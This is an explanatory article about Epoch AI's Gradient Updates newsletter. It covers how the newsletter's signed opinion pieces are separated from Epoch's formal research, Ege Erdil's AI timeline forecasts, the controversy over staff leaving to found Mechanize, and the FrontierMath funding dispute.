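# Epoch AI's Gradient Updates: how a research organization separates its authors' opinions from its own research

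## What is Gradient Updates, and how does it differ from Epoch AI's reports?

Gradient Updates is a newsletter of signed commentary on artificial intelligence that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization, has published since December 2024. The name is a machine learning term for the small correction that a training algorithm makes to a model's parameters at each step. Epoch publishes its reports as its own work, while a newsletter post gives the views of the people who signed it. Epoch takes no side on AI policy as an organization, but its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it encourages staff to offer personal opinions.

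Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. In 2022 they published a paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and its success led them to found an organization. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* names seven founders, including Sevilla, and describes plans to analyse trends in machine learning and build quantitative models to forecast when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch's databases now cover AI models, chips, data centers and investment. It also tests new models and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for measuring what AI can do. The best known is FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *For press* page describes the organization as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit".

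### From one author to many

Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, led the newsletter and wrote most of the early issues. He set out the plan in *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) on 13 December 2024, a week after the first issue. Each week's issue would cover one carefully chosen topic, with no roundup of headlines, investments or product releases. The posts would be "less formal than a full-length paper or technical report" but have more substance than an industry news brief. The first issue covered the effect of US export controls on Chinese companies' ability to develop AI. In the second, Erdil explained how outsiders could tell that the leading language models of late 2024 were much smaller than GPT-4, and why AI companies had not released larger ones. In the announcement, Erdil described the newsletter's formality and depth but did not say whose opinions the posts would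 express.

Gradient Updates soon published opinions. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in March 2025, Erdil (2025) argued that people who extrapolate from AI's present abilities will badly underestimate its future ones. He supported this with a rough calculation. He assumed that finding a learning algorithm as good as the human brain's could take anywhere from the computation already spent on the search up to 10^45 operations, and he gave each order of magnitude in that range equal weight. He based the upper limit on the physical limits on evolution. If the cumulative computation spent on the search grows about a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is about 20%. Erdil halved this because the model itself might be wrong, then added that the real figure should be well above 10%, since engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more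 computation.

Seven weeks later, Erdil (2025) published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, a post that reads as much more cautious about AI. His median forecast was about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning that AI can do every job people can do from home on a computer. He gave it around a 30% chance of happening within ten years and noted that many others at Epoch expected it much sooner.

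Erdil left Epoch in 2025, when several of its staff founded the company Mechanize, and other writers took over. In May 2025 Epoch ran a guest post, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by Henry Josephson, a research manager at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago. Josephson (2025) reported his team's experiments on a small language model and concluded that the algorithmic advances that have mattered most needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. In July, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a US national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by two years.

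By 2026 the newsletter had no clear lead author. Thirteen people wrote the ten issues that Epoch published between 25 May and 27 August 2026. Anson Ho, one of Epoch's founders, wrote or co-wrote five of them. Sevilla co-wrote another, on whether demand for AI computing is outrunning supply.

### Reports, Data Insights and Gradient Updates

Besides the newsletter, Epoch's two main written formats are reports and Data Insights. Epoch also publishes papers, which it groups with reports as formal work.

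| | Report | Data Insight | Gradient Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To present Epoch's research on a question | To show one trend or measurement drawn from data | To comment on one question, often with an argument or a forecast |
| **Length** | Longer | Short and self-contained | "Shorter" in Epoch's description, though some issues are very long |
| **Byline** | Usually named researchers, sometimes "The Epoch AI Team" | Named researchers | Named authors, at times from outside Epoch |
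| **Whose view** | Epoch's, by implication | Epoch's, by implication | The authors' |

Epoch AI endorses its reports only by implication. On the series page for its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, it contrasts the posts with "our formal reports and papers" and says that it does not necessarily endorse the posts. A reader can infer that it does endorse the reports. That contrast does not mention Data Insights, but Epoch handles them in the same way as reports. The July edition of its news digest, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), included two new Data Insights, described as "digestible snapshots", and one new Gradient Update. Epoch attached a notice about authors' views only to the Gradient Update.

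It is hard to tell the formats apart by their bylines. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Kelly Hong as the sole author of the November 2026 report on how well the newest AI models do real work. For that report, Epoch gave six models tasks from its own office and found that none met its standard for an employee. Some writers also work in more than one format. In August 2026, Josh You and Lynette Bye wrote a newsletter issue on how fast Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are growing. In November, Josh You published a Data Insight on how fast the same companies' spending on computing is growing. Although the subjects are similar, Epoch's rules classify the newsletter issue as commentary and the Data Insight as a finding.

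The newsletter publishes factual analysis as well as opinion. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists the five most viewed issues of that year. In one, Josh You estimated that an average ChatGPT query used less energy than running a lightbulb for five minutes, a figure that the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, later corroborated. Another explained three techniques behind a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch could have published either as research without much rewriting. In a third, which was plainly an argument, Erdil and a co-author held that most of the economic value of AI will come from automating tasks across the whole economy, and comparatively little from speeding up research and development.

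Length doesn't reliably distinguish newsletter issues from reports either. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 issue by Ho, has five sections, an appendix with a table of published estimates, and 29 notes. It covers software progress, the yearly fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. The table includes a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used a statistical model to estimate that progress at 3× a year. The table gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64× for this estimate, which comes from a later calculation with updated data and is wider than the paper's. In the newsletter, Ho's personal best guess was about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He warned that the guess might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". He also described a criticism by the researcher Parker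 Whitfill, which implies that growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers estimated, and admitted that this might be a "devastating rebuttal".

Comparing papers with signed posts is probably the most useful way to see what the newsletter is for. Ho could use a paper to report what a model and a dataset yield, and a signed post to say what he believed after weighing several such results, how little he trusted some of them, and that he had been wrong. The drawback is that a reader who wants to quote "Epoch's estimate" of software progress now has two numbers, the newer of which is Ho's personal estimate.

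On its website, Epoch separates the newsletter from its reports partly through labels. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* preserves a March 2026 copy of the publications page, which lists 42 reports, 24 updates, 22 papers and two "viewpoints" but has no category for the newsletter. Epoch's topic pages mix the formats. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, for example, lists newsletter issues from May 2026 in the same column as a report and labels each issue "Newsletter".

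### The disclaimer

Epoch AI's notice about authors' views varies slightly in wording. On the series page, Epoch AI promises "shorter, more opinionated commentary" and states that the posts "reflect the views of their authors" and that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them. Above Ho's issue on software progress, it says the newsletter is for "more opinionated or informal takes" and that the posts "solely represent the views of the authors". The same text appeared above a July 2026 issue when it was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In that issue, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) complained that forecasters who expect nanotechnology within a few years of automated AI research seldom work out how hard nanotechnology is to build.

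Both versions leave open how many people at Epoch agree with a post. "Not necessarily" can apply to a post that everyone there agrees with or to one that only its author believes. The notice also covers Epoch's leadership. When Sevilla co-writes a newsletter issue, Epoch asks readers to take it as the view of Sevilla and his co-author, even though he directs the organization.

Epoch seems to have added the notice to the posts between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, well after the newsletter began. The notice is missing from the December 2024 announcement and from the website versions of Erdil's March and April 2025 issues and Josephson's guest post in May. Berg and Ho's July 2025 issue also opens without it. The earliest dated example is from 23 December 2025, when Epoch AI introduced Gradient Updates as commentary by specific authors, "without necessarily representing the views of Epoch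 AI as a whole". By 2026 the full notice appeared at the top of posts. The series page is undated, so the notice there could be older.

In the first half of 2025, a visitor who followed a link straight to an issue had to work out from other signs whose view it was. Erdil's April post has his name at the top, uses the first person throughout and mentions colleagues who disagree. Josephson's post opens by identifying him as a guest with two jobs elsewhere. But reports also have names at the top, and Erdil's post appeared on Epoch's own site under Epoch's name.

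### What is known about review

Epoch's process for turning drafts into publications is only partly public. The fullest account dates from 2022, two years before the newsletter existed. A reader commenting on Epoch's launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how it decided what to publish, since writing about the growth of AI models might encourage companies to build bigger ones. Epoch replied that its policy at the time let any staff member object when a colleague announced plans to publish a paper or blog post. The staff would then discuss the piece and hold it back if they concluded that its harms outweighed its benefits. If they could not agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. Epoch shared some of the unpublished work privately with selected readers.

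Another reader asked how often this had happened. Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces, none of which led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three cases in which Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article because it might not want to draw attention to the topic. He thought the staff were good at foreseeing problems and acting on them early, which would explain why formal objections changed so little. This account relies on Sevilla's memory alone, and it covers a period when Epoch was very young.

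The 2022 policy was a check for harm that covered both papers and blog posts. It did not address whether they were correct. Epoch's current commitments, listed in *Making sense of AI*, include publishing openly, being transparent about how it reached its conclusions and staying impartial. They do not include a review procedure, let alone one that treats reports and newsletter posts differently. Epoch's description of its reports and papers as "formal" is therefore not evidence of outside peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a manuscript to independent experts, though some of the papers may have gone through it.

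Ho thanked 13 people for feedback and support on his software progress issue, including Sevilla, several other colleagues and researchers from elsewhere. Josephson credited David Owen and Ho, both of Epoch, with pointing out material that he used. So colleagues read at least some newsletter posts carefully before they appear. Formal work can also contain mistakes. In a note to the software progress issue, Ho reported that Whitfill had found a bug in the code behind the 2024 paper, though fixing it changed the numbers very little. Epoch's description of the two formats leaves unclear whether reports go through stricter checks than newsletter posts.

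### Pace and present status

Epoch has always described Gradient Updates as a weekly newsletter, but it has come out less often. Epoch published 37 issues in 2025, about three a month, along with 36 Data Insights. The ten issues from 25 May to 27 August 2026 came out about ten days apart on average, with gaps of two days to three weeks.

On 4 December 2026, the series page listed nothing newer than the issue of 27 August, fourteen weeks earlier. Epoch as a whole had not slowed down. It published at least five reports and three Data Insights in November alone.

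Epoch also kept publishing signed articles on Substack, the platform it uses to email its newsletters. Several retold Epoch's reports for a wider audience, usually with Bye as co-author. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarized a report by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye had published a Substack article on the same finding on 28 September. On 2 October, Jason Li and Bye published one on Li's report about how many AI agents the world's chips could run. Stewart's digest covers the reports at length but includes no Gradient Update among its highlights.

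There is little evidence that this is a change of approach, with popular versions of Epoch's research replacing free-standing commentary. Epoch was already publishing signed Substack articles outside the series in August, when four authors wrote about a gap in US economic statistics. The series page does not list that article. Epoch's Substack menu still had a Gradient Updates heading when the newest article there was dated 9 October. In early December, Epoch still called the series "our weekly newsletter" on the series page, with no notice of a pause, an ending or a new name.

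## Why does Epoch let its staff argue and disagree in public?

Sevilla, Epoch's director, has explained at some length why the organization stays neutral, but has said little about why its staff should publish their own opinions. The fullest statement is *What is Epoch?*, which he published on Epoch AI's website on 5 June 2025. Gradient Updates was six months old by then, and four of Epoch's staff had recently left to found Mechanize. Sevilla was explaining an existing practice, so his reasons may differ from the ones Epoch had when it started the newsletter.

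### The case for neutrality

Sevilla argues that, by default, a few people who work closely with AI hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. Epoch tries to narrow that gap by publishing data. Sevilla believes that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, though he expects to disagree with some of the decisions that Epoch's work informs. By this reasoning, Epoch can be useful without first deciding what anyone should do about AI.

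Epoch's staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and as an organization Epoch is "decidedly neutral" on the question. It will take on a project that speeds up or slows down AI if the project's main purpose is to improve public understanding. Sevilla concedes that much of Epoch's research may help to advance AI. His examples include FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned, and research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Epoch's policy considers a project's purpose but not its effects, and someone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous has little reason to care whether Epoch intended to speed it up.

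Epoch AI doesn't recommend policies, but it may point out what a policy would do. Sevilla's example is a law that applies only to developers who use more than a set amount of training compute. Epoch might estimate how many developers the law would cover, and add that keeping the number small will mean raising the threshold. That comes close to advice, but Epoch would take no position on whether the law should cover few developers or many. Sevilla adds that staff are "encouraged to offer their personal opinions".

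Sevilla gives no reason when he encourages staff to disagree in public. Epoch's neutrality doesn't explain it, since a neutral organization could just as well ask its staff to keep quiet. He comes closest to a reason elsewhere, when he says he thinks a plurality of views inside Epoch is important for its ability to work out what will happen with AI.

### Which benefits are argued and which are shown

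The best-supported benefit is that people who disagree about AI can use the same data. This benefit comes from the data being neutral, and would be just as large if nobody at Epoch ever published an opinion. Sevilla has pointed out that two well-known forecasts of very fast AI progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both. Epoch's clients have included the British government, Google and an electricity research institute. This range of users fits Epoch's stated aim of producing information that anyone reasoning seriously about AI should start from, whatever their politics.

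Signed commentary makes reasoning more visible, as Ho's personal estimate of software progress did. Erdil's April 2025 forecast, discussed below, is another good example because he gave enough of his numbers for readers to check them against events a year and a half later.

Speed is a weaker reason for letting staff disagree in public. Epoch AI lists urgency among its commitments and says it keeps up with AI by moving quickly and getting early feedback. A signed post should be quicker to publish than a report, because the author doesn't need colleagues to agree with the conclusion. But in 2025 Epoch published almost as many Data Insights as newsletter issues, so it could evidently work fast without publishing opinion.

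Sevilla wrote that Epoch is excited to employ people with different beliefs about AI as long as their paths fit its mission. Their beliefs did differ. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, while another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left to help found Mechanize, which aims to automate work. It is not known whether the freedom to publish attracted either of them to Epoch or kept them there longer.

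The remaining reason is error correction, which is the core of the plurality argument. People who start from different assumptions should catch one another's mistakes and so understand a question better than a group that agrees from the start. Sevilla asserted this in passing and offered no evidence. A proper test would compare the staff's forecasts with what happened and check whether the group did better than its members did alone. The public record has no such test, only a disagreement between two colleagues that anyone can follow.

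### Erdil and Barnett

In March 2025, Epoch released a long podcast in which two of its researchers, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, compared their AI timelines. Based on the staff's internal forecasting exercises, Barnett thought that Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch and that his own were at or near the shortest. Erdil's median estimate of the time until economic growth exceeds 5% a year for a couple of years in a row was about 35 years, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years.

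Barnett's median estimate was that growth would reach 30% a year in about 20 years or slightly more. He expected AI capable of producing such growth within 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner, but was only 70 to 80% sure that the growth would follow. So even one person's forecast can differ by several years depending on whether it is about AI's capabilities or its economic effects.

The two agreed on a lot. Both expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work across the whole economy, rather than from a "country of geniuses in a data center" making scientific discoveries. Barnett called this "a standard Epochean view". They also agreed that ordinary work is harder to automate than it looks, for a reason related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy.

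Erdil bases his version of the paradox on how much people vary in skill. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to go from the level of a middling club chess player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess. Such skills should be relatively easy for machines to match. Evolution has probably optimized people much more for skills that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects or adjusting a plan when something goes wrong, so those should be harder for machines to match.

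Erdil and Barnett both gave examples from the AI of early 2025. Anthropic's model Claude took about 72 hours to get out of one area of a Pokémon game, though it could have told a stuck human player what to do. Barnett had tried an AI agent on routine computer tasks and watched it return to the same pages repeatedly. Erdil took this to mean that there was no clear trend in practical competence to extrapolate, however fast AI was improving at mathematics and programming.

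Erdil and Barnett agreed on a lot, but their dates differed by a factor of about three. Barnett suggested that this was because they had started with different expectations. Before studying AI, Erdil would have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away, while Barnett would have guessed that it would arrive in the late twenty-first century. They may have revised their guesses by similar amounts since then. If so, arguing more over the same evidence would not do much to bring their dates closer.

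Barnett also pressed Erdil on the direction of his revisions, since someone who keeps shortening a forecast and expects to shorten it again should shorten it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to establish a bias. His median estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job had fallen from 40 years in November 2023 to about 30. He admitted that he had underestimated progress in mathematics, but said he had changed his estimate mostly because AI companies' revenue grew faster than he had predicted. Erdil deserves credit for correcting his errors in public, but this is weak support for the plurality argument because he attributed the change to revenue figures rather than to a colleague's persuasion.

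### Erdil's numbers

Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a median of 20 years until such work is fully automated. On the podcast a month or so earlier, his figure for AI merely being able to do the work was 30 years, though that should come no later than full automation. The issue doesn't mention the change. The difference probably reflects how loosely forecasters hold such medians.

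Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells its chips to most of the AI industry. He would count remote work as automated when that revenue reached $20 trillion a year. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of those wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Erdil cut this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind.

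| Trend in Nvidia's revenue | How it grows | Time to $20 trillion a year, from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Geometric** | Roughly doubles every year | 7 to 8 years |
| **Intermediate** | Growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling | Multiple decades |
| **Linear** | Annualized revenue rises by $20 billion every quarter | Centuries |

Erdil thought the intermediate trend was the most plausible. Nvidia's revenue had grown in a roughly straight line since early 2023, and fast-growing industries usually slow down. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom. He put the chance of full automation within ten years at 30% to allow for the possibility that growth would not slow.

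The spending threshold is the weakest part of this projection because it requires spending on AI to match the wages that AI replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, $2 trillion would be enough, and the geometric trend would reach that level more than three years earlier.

Erdil also arrived at 20 years by estimating computing power. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaced. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would pay for about 10^26 operations a second, around ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He took 20 years as a reasonable default for when AI's work would become more important to the economy than people's.

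One objection is that speed is valuable in itself. A company might pay to run AI researchers at many times human speed long before anyone could afford to replace every office worker. If those researchers made AI much cheaper and better, AI would automate the rest of the economy sooner than the brain comparison implies. This is the idea behind a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software very rapidly without much growth in hardware.

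Erdil doubted it for three reasons. A researcher's job is about as messy as other remote jobs, so AI won't automate it much earlier. Research also needs computing power and data for experiments, which extra thinking can't replace. And many software improvements work only at a large scale, so they too depend on hardware. He admitted these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of hardware no more than doubled. Three weeks later, the experiments in Josephson's guest issue lent some support to his point about computing power.

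### How the forecast has fared

Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed so far. The company reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Annualized revenue therefore rose by about $59 billion a quarter, nearly three times Erdil's linear trend, and the yearly growth almost exactly matches the doubling in his geometric trend. If the doubling continued, revenue would pass $20 trillion in 2032, in line with the original 7-to-8-year extrapolation.

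Nvidia's growth may soon slow. The company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its fiscal year 2028, which begins in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That is close to what Erdil would predict, since on his intermediate trend, growth of 103% would fall to about 72% after revenue doubled once more. If growth kept slowing at that rate, revenue would reach $20 trillion between about 2039 and 2043, depending on how one measures the growth rate. One year of doubling therefore doesn't refute him, though it counts against the view that the slowdown was already under way in early 2025.

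Erdil now expects automation sooner than he did in April 2025, when his median for the full automation of remote work was about 2045. On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Patel gave Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040.

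These forecasts may not be of the same thing. Patel's summary doesn't define "full automation", which could cover physical work as well as remote work. If Erdil meant only remote work, his median moved about five years earlier in nineteen months. If he meant all work, the change is larger, because he now expects a harder milestone before the date he once gave for an easier one.

Erdil's change of mind is easier to see on the software-only singularity. In Patel's transcript, he gave it a 10 to 20% chance within three years, up from about 10% within ten years. The wording changed here too, but he now meant something like ten years of progress in six months, which is faster than the tenfold speed-up of 2025. His estimate was still much lower than Kokotajlo's, which was above 50%.

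Epoch has not needed to revise anything because the forecast was Erdil's. It is still on Epoch's website under his name, with a note that he is a former researcher. This is convenient for an organization that wants to publish forecasts without vouching for them, but it means nobody at Epoch is responsible for telling readers when the author has changed his mind.

### Disagreement after Erdil

Other writers have since taken up the questions that Erdil left open. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argued that both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. In their July 2026 issue, Denain and Ho proposed gauging how hard a future technology is to build by assuming a specific level of AI ability and estimating how long such AI would need to develop it.

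Denain and Ho also contradicted Erdil on his central point. They found it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, and said the bottlenecks didn't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this. Epoch's newsletter has therefore published opposite judgments on one of the most important questions in AI forecasting. But Erdil had left Epoch by then, so the difference partly reflects a change of staff rather than an argument between colleagues.

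While he was there, the range of opinion at Epoch may have been narrower than Sevilla's word "plurality" suggests. In *aog's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, aog described Epoch as its own scene with "a distinct set of thinkers, beliefs, and implied calls to ...", and listed long timelines among its key ideas. Barnett's remark about a standard Epochean view also suggests this. He also said on the podcast that people outside Epoch held much shorter timelines than his, and that his differed from those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by about the same factor of three as from Erdil's. A month later Barnett and Erdil, who had represented opposite ends of Epoch's debate, founded Mechanize with Besiroglu, so their disagreement about dates had evidently not stopped them from agreeing about what to do.

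## What happened when staff opinions became controversial?

In mid-April 2025, three Epoch staff members, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, announced Mechanize, a company based on an opinion from the newsletter. They planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would teach AI to do people's jobs. In their announcement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *You Better Mechanize*, they called the potential market "absurdly large" because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Barnett described the company as a big bet on the founders' view that AI's main value will come from broad automation.

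Accounts differ on how many people left. Three founders signed the announcement, but Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI in June that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had left to create Mechanize, which makes four. He didn't name the fourth, who was probably an early employee and not a founder. Sevilla himself stayed, and corrected a critic who thought he was leaving too.

### The argument behind the company

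Erdil and Barnett had written a March 2025 issue of Gradient Updates, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued against the view, common among heads of AI companies, that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing research and development.

They began with US productivity statistics. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public R&D roughly the same again, so R&D explains only a fifth of the growth. Investment in equipment and other capital explains about half. The United States also spends around 20 times as much on labor in general as on R&D labor, so automating ordinary work would be more lucrative than automating R&D.

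Erdil thinks AI won't automate research much sooner than other work. To support this view, he and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six relied on abstract reasoning alone. Much of the rest involved physical work, such as handling toxic materials or operating laboratory instruments.

They acknowledged that the statistics might understate R&D's contribution to growth, since much of its benefit goes to companies that didn't pay for it, but they thought this was unlikely to reverse their conclusion. One reader raised the harder problem that R&D's past share of growth may be a poor guide to its future share. Human researchers take decades to train and can manage only a few hours of hard thinking a day, and automated researchers wouldn't have those limits.

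Erdil and Barnett ended the issue with advice for AI companies, which they suspected would make more money from agents that can browse the web and operate office software than from "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoning models. They added that these ordinary abilities would probably be more important to benchmark than performance on research tasks. A few weeks later, they were founders of a company that built benchmarks and training environments for such abilities.

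### What the authors disclosed

Erdil and Barnett did not mention a company or any plan to start one in the March issue. They may not have had a firm plan yet. But Mechanize launched with seven named investors, who must have taken some time to recruit, so the founders could well have been thinking about the company when they wrote the issue.

The April issue is a clearer case. Erdil published his argument for long AI timelines about a week after Mechanize launched. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported on 23 April that Barnett had already left Epoch but that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay "for another month or so". Erdil was therefore writing about the automation of remote work both as an Epoch researcher and as co-founder of a company that hoped to bring it about. He didn't mention Mechanize in the issue, and the author's note on Epoch's website doesn't name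 it either.

Erdil had a real but indirect interest in the forecast. thezvi thought that speeding up practical automation, as Mechanize intended, could make sense if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was decades away, but would leave the world less time to prepare if it was close. An argument for long timelines was therefore also a defense of the company. But saying full automation is "probably 20 years away" is a strange way to promote it, and Erdil had given even longer timelines before. There is little reason to think Mechanize changed his forecast, but readers should have been able to judge that for themselves.

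In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Dwarkesh Patel introduced a podcast with Erdil and Besiroglu by noting that he was an angel investor in their company. Another investor also disclosed a stake when defending the founders online. Without such a disclosure at Epoch, one reader who disagreed with the March argument said it was hard to tell whether it came from bad reasoning or was meant to promote a start-up. The disclaimer that Epoch later added to its newsletter wouldn't have helped, because readers can know that an opinion is the author's own without knowing what the author stands to gain from it.

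### Whether Epoch was a safety organization

Many of the angriest critics came from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. Dyos reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". The researcher Richard Ngo found it jarring that people who had built evaluations of AI as a public good would use that work to speed up AI.

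Besiroglu disputed that Mechanize's founders had ever belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, agreed. Lin wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to faster AI, so he did not feel betrayed. Ngo replied that the founders had benefited enough from that community for his criticism to stand. Oliver Habryka thought they had clearly communicated safety priorities, but the statement he quoted as evidence, about taking AI risks seriously, was one made three months earlier by Sevilla, who was not a founder.

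The complaint about donors' money was more concrete. Epoch's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also supports work on AI safety. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from it totaling about $13 million between 2022 and 2024. One critic accused Barnett of taking safety money and using the results to do the opposite of what the donors wanted. Another asked whether an organization whose views had changed since it raised its money should offer to return some of it, but conceded that the donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for.

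Barnett answered that none of that money had gone into Mechanize and that, as far as he knew, the grant that supported him had never mentioned slowing down AI. He also denied that employees owe lasting loyalty to the preferences of their employer's donors. On the known facts, he was right about the money. But donors may still have misunderstood what kind of organization they were funding, and several people who defended the founders thought some had.

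### What staff may do with what they learn

Chris Leong made a more careful objection. He agreed that a forecasting organization should hire people with different views to counter bias. But he argued that outsiders need to be able to talk freely to its staff, and will stop doing so if the staff might use what they hear to profit from accelerating AI. Leong called the founding of Mechanize a "massive burning of the commons" and predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money.

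An Epoch employee, who was not speaking for the organization, replied that this attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee argued that people will use their knowledge for the purposes they think best, and that the safety community would be worse off if it got its forecasts only from committed safety advocates. Another commenter asked whether the same rule would apply to people who left OpenAI over safety concerns, since presumably nobody wants them to use their experience only in ways that OpenAI would approve of.

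Leong then proposed a compromise in a text that he had ChatGPT write and said he fully endorsed. An organization could hire people with any beliefs about AI, but use social norms and possibly contracts to discourage conflicts of interest, such as founding a company that speeds up AI. His opponent asked who would sign such a contract and doubted that it would be legal. The opponent also argued that a norm strong enough to work would drive away the nonconformists the organization needed. Leong's text itself included the caveat that the people most willing to accept the rule might be those already most worried about AI.

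These objections are convincing against a ban on founding companies but much weaker against a duty to disclose. Epoch could require authors to declare any business interest in what they write about without requiring them to hold any particular belief. It could also ask staff who are setting up a company to stop publishing on the company's field until they leave Epoch. One of the more measured critics pointed out that governments often go further and temporarily restrict what former officials may do.

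Another question was whether Mechanize would use Epoch's own work. Epoch had run pilot projects on benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, close to what Mechanize planned to make. Barnett said the founders did not plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs. Leong thought the word could permit a lot. In June, Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI that Epoch might negotiate a deal at a fair price when staff want to make money from work they did there. He didn't say whether it had made one with Mechanize.

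### Sevilla's own views

Epoch's director, Sevilla, was soon drawn into the dispute and set out his beliefs on social media, including that "on net I support faster development of AI". He expected nearly full automation of society by about 2045 and saw a 15% chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity overall. He wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, and was more concerned that a few people would gain too much power or that humans would gradually lose influence as AI took over their roles.

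Sevilla also said he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit, since for older relatives it could matter a great deal whether rapid growth came in 10 years or 20. He would refuse a hypothetical 100-year delay that cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then, but he would seriously consider it if it made the risk 100 times smaller. He added that he should not make such a decision alone.

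Critics took this as a reason to distrust Epoch. Some said that a person in Sevilla's position should weigh everyone's interests equally, like a politician. Others doubted that reducing the risk of catastrophe was among his main reasons for running Epoch. A Google DeepMind researcher defended him as sincerely motivated by that risk, among other things. Sevilla replied that his views differed from those of his employees and of Epoch as an organization. He said he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He also noted that *AI 2027*, which he disagrees with, relies on Epoch's data.

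That reply works for the data but less well for decisions about what Epoch studies. A director has a lot of influence over which benchmarks Epoch builds and which clients it accepts, and one who wants faster AI may see less harm in a project that speeds it up. Epoch, as an organization, also reposted the Mechanize announcement and wished the founders luck, which some critics read as tacit approval.

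Still, the critics were arguing about Sevilla's motives, not about any figure Epoch had published. His openness made him an easier target than a director who kept quiet. One critic felt bad about singling him out because he had been so open, and guessed that for every organization as transparent as Epoch, at least three only pretended to care about AI risk.

### The FrontierMath affair

Epoch had already damaged its credibility three months before Mechanize, over an issue unrelated to staff opinions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that Epoch kept this from the public until the day of the announcement. An Epoch contractor then complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the people who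 wrote the problems had not known about the funding. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians had written them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI, besides funding the benchmark, had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see nearly all of the solutions. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that Epoch could test models independently. It had not finished that set when it published the explanation, so the set could not have been used to check o3's December score. Many contributors had believed that only Epoch would hold the problems. Outsiders could not rule out an unfair advantage, though none of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

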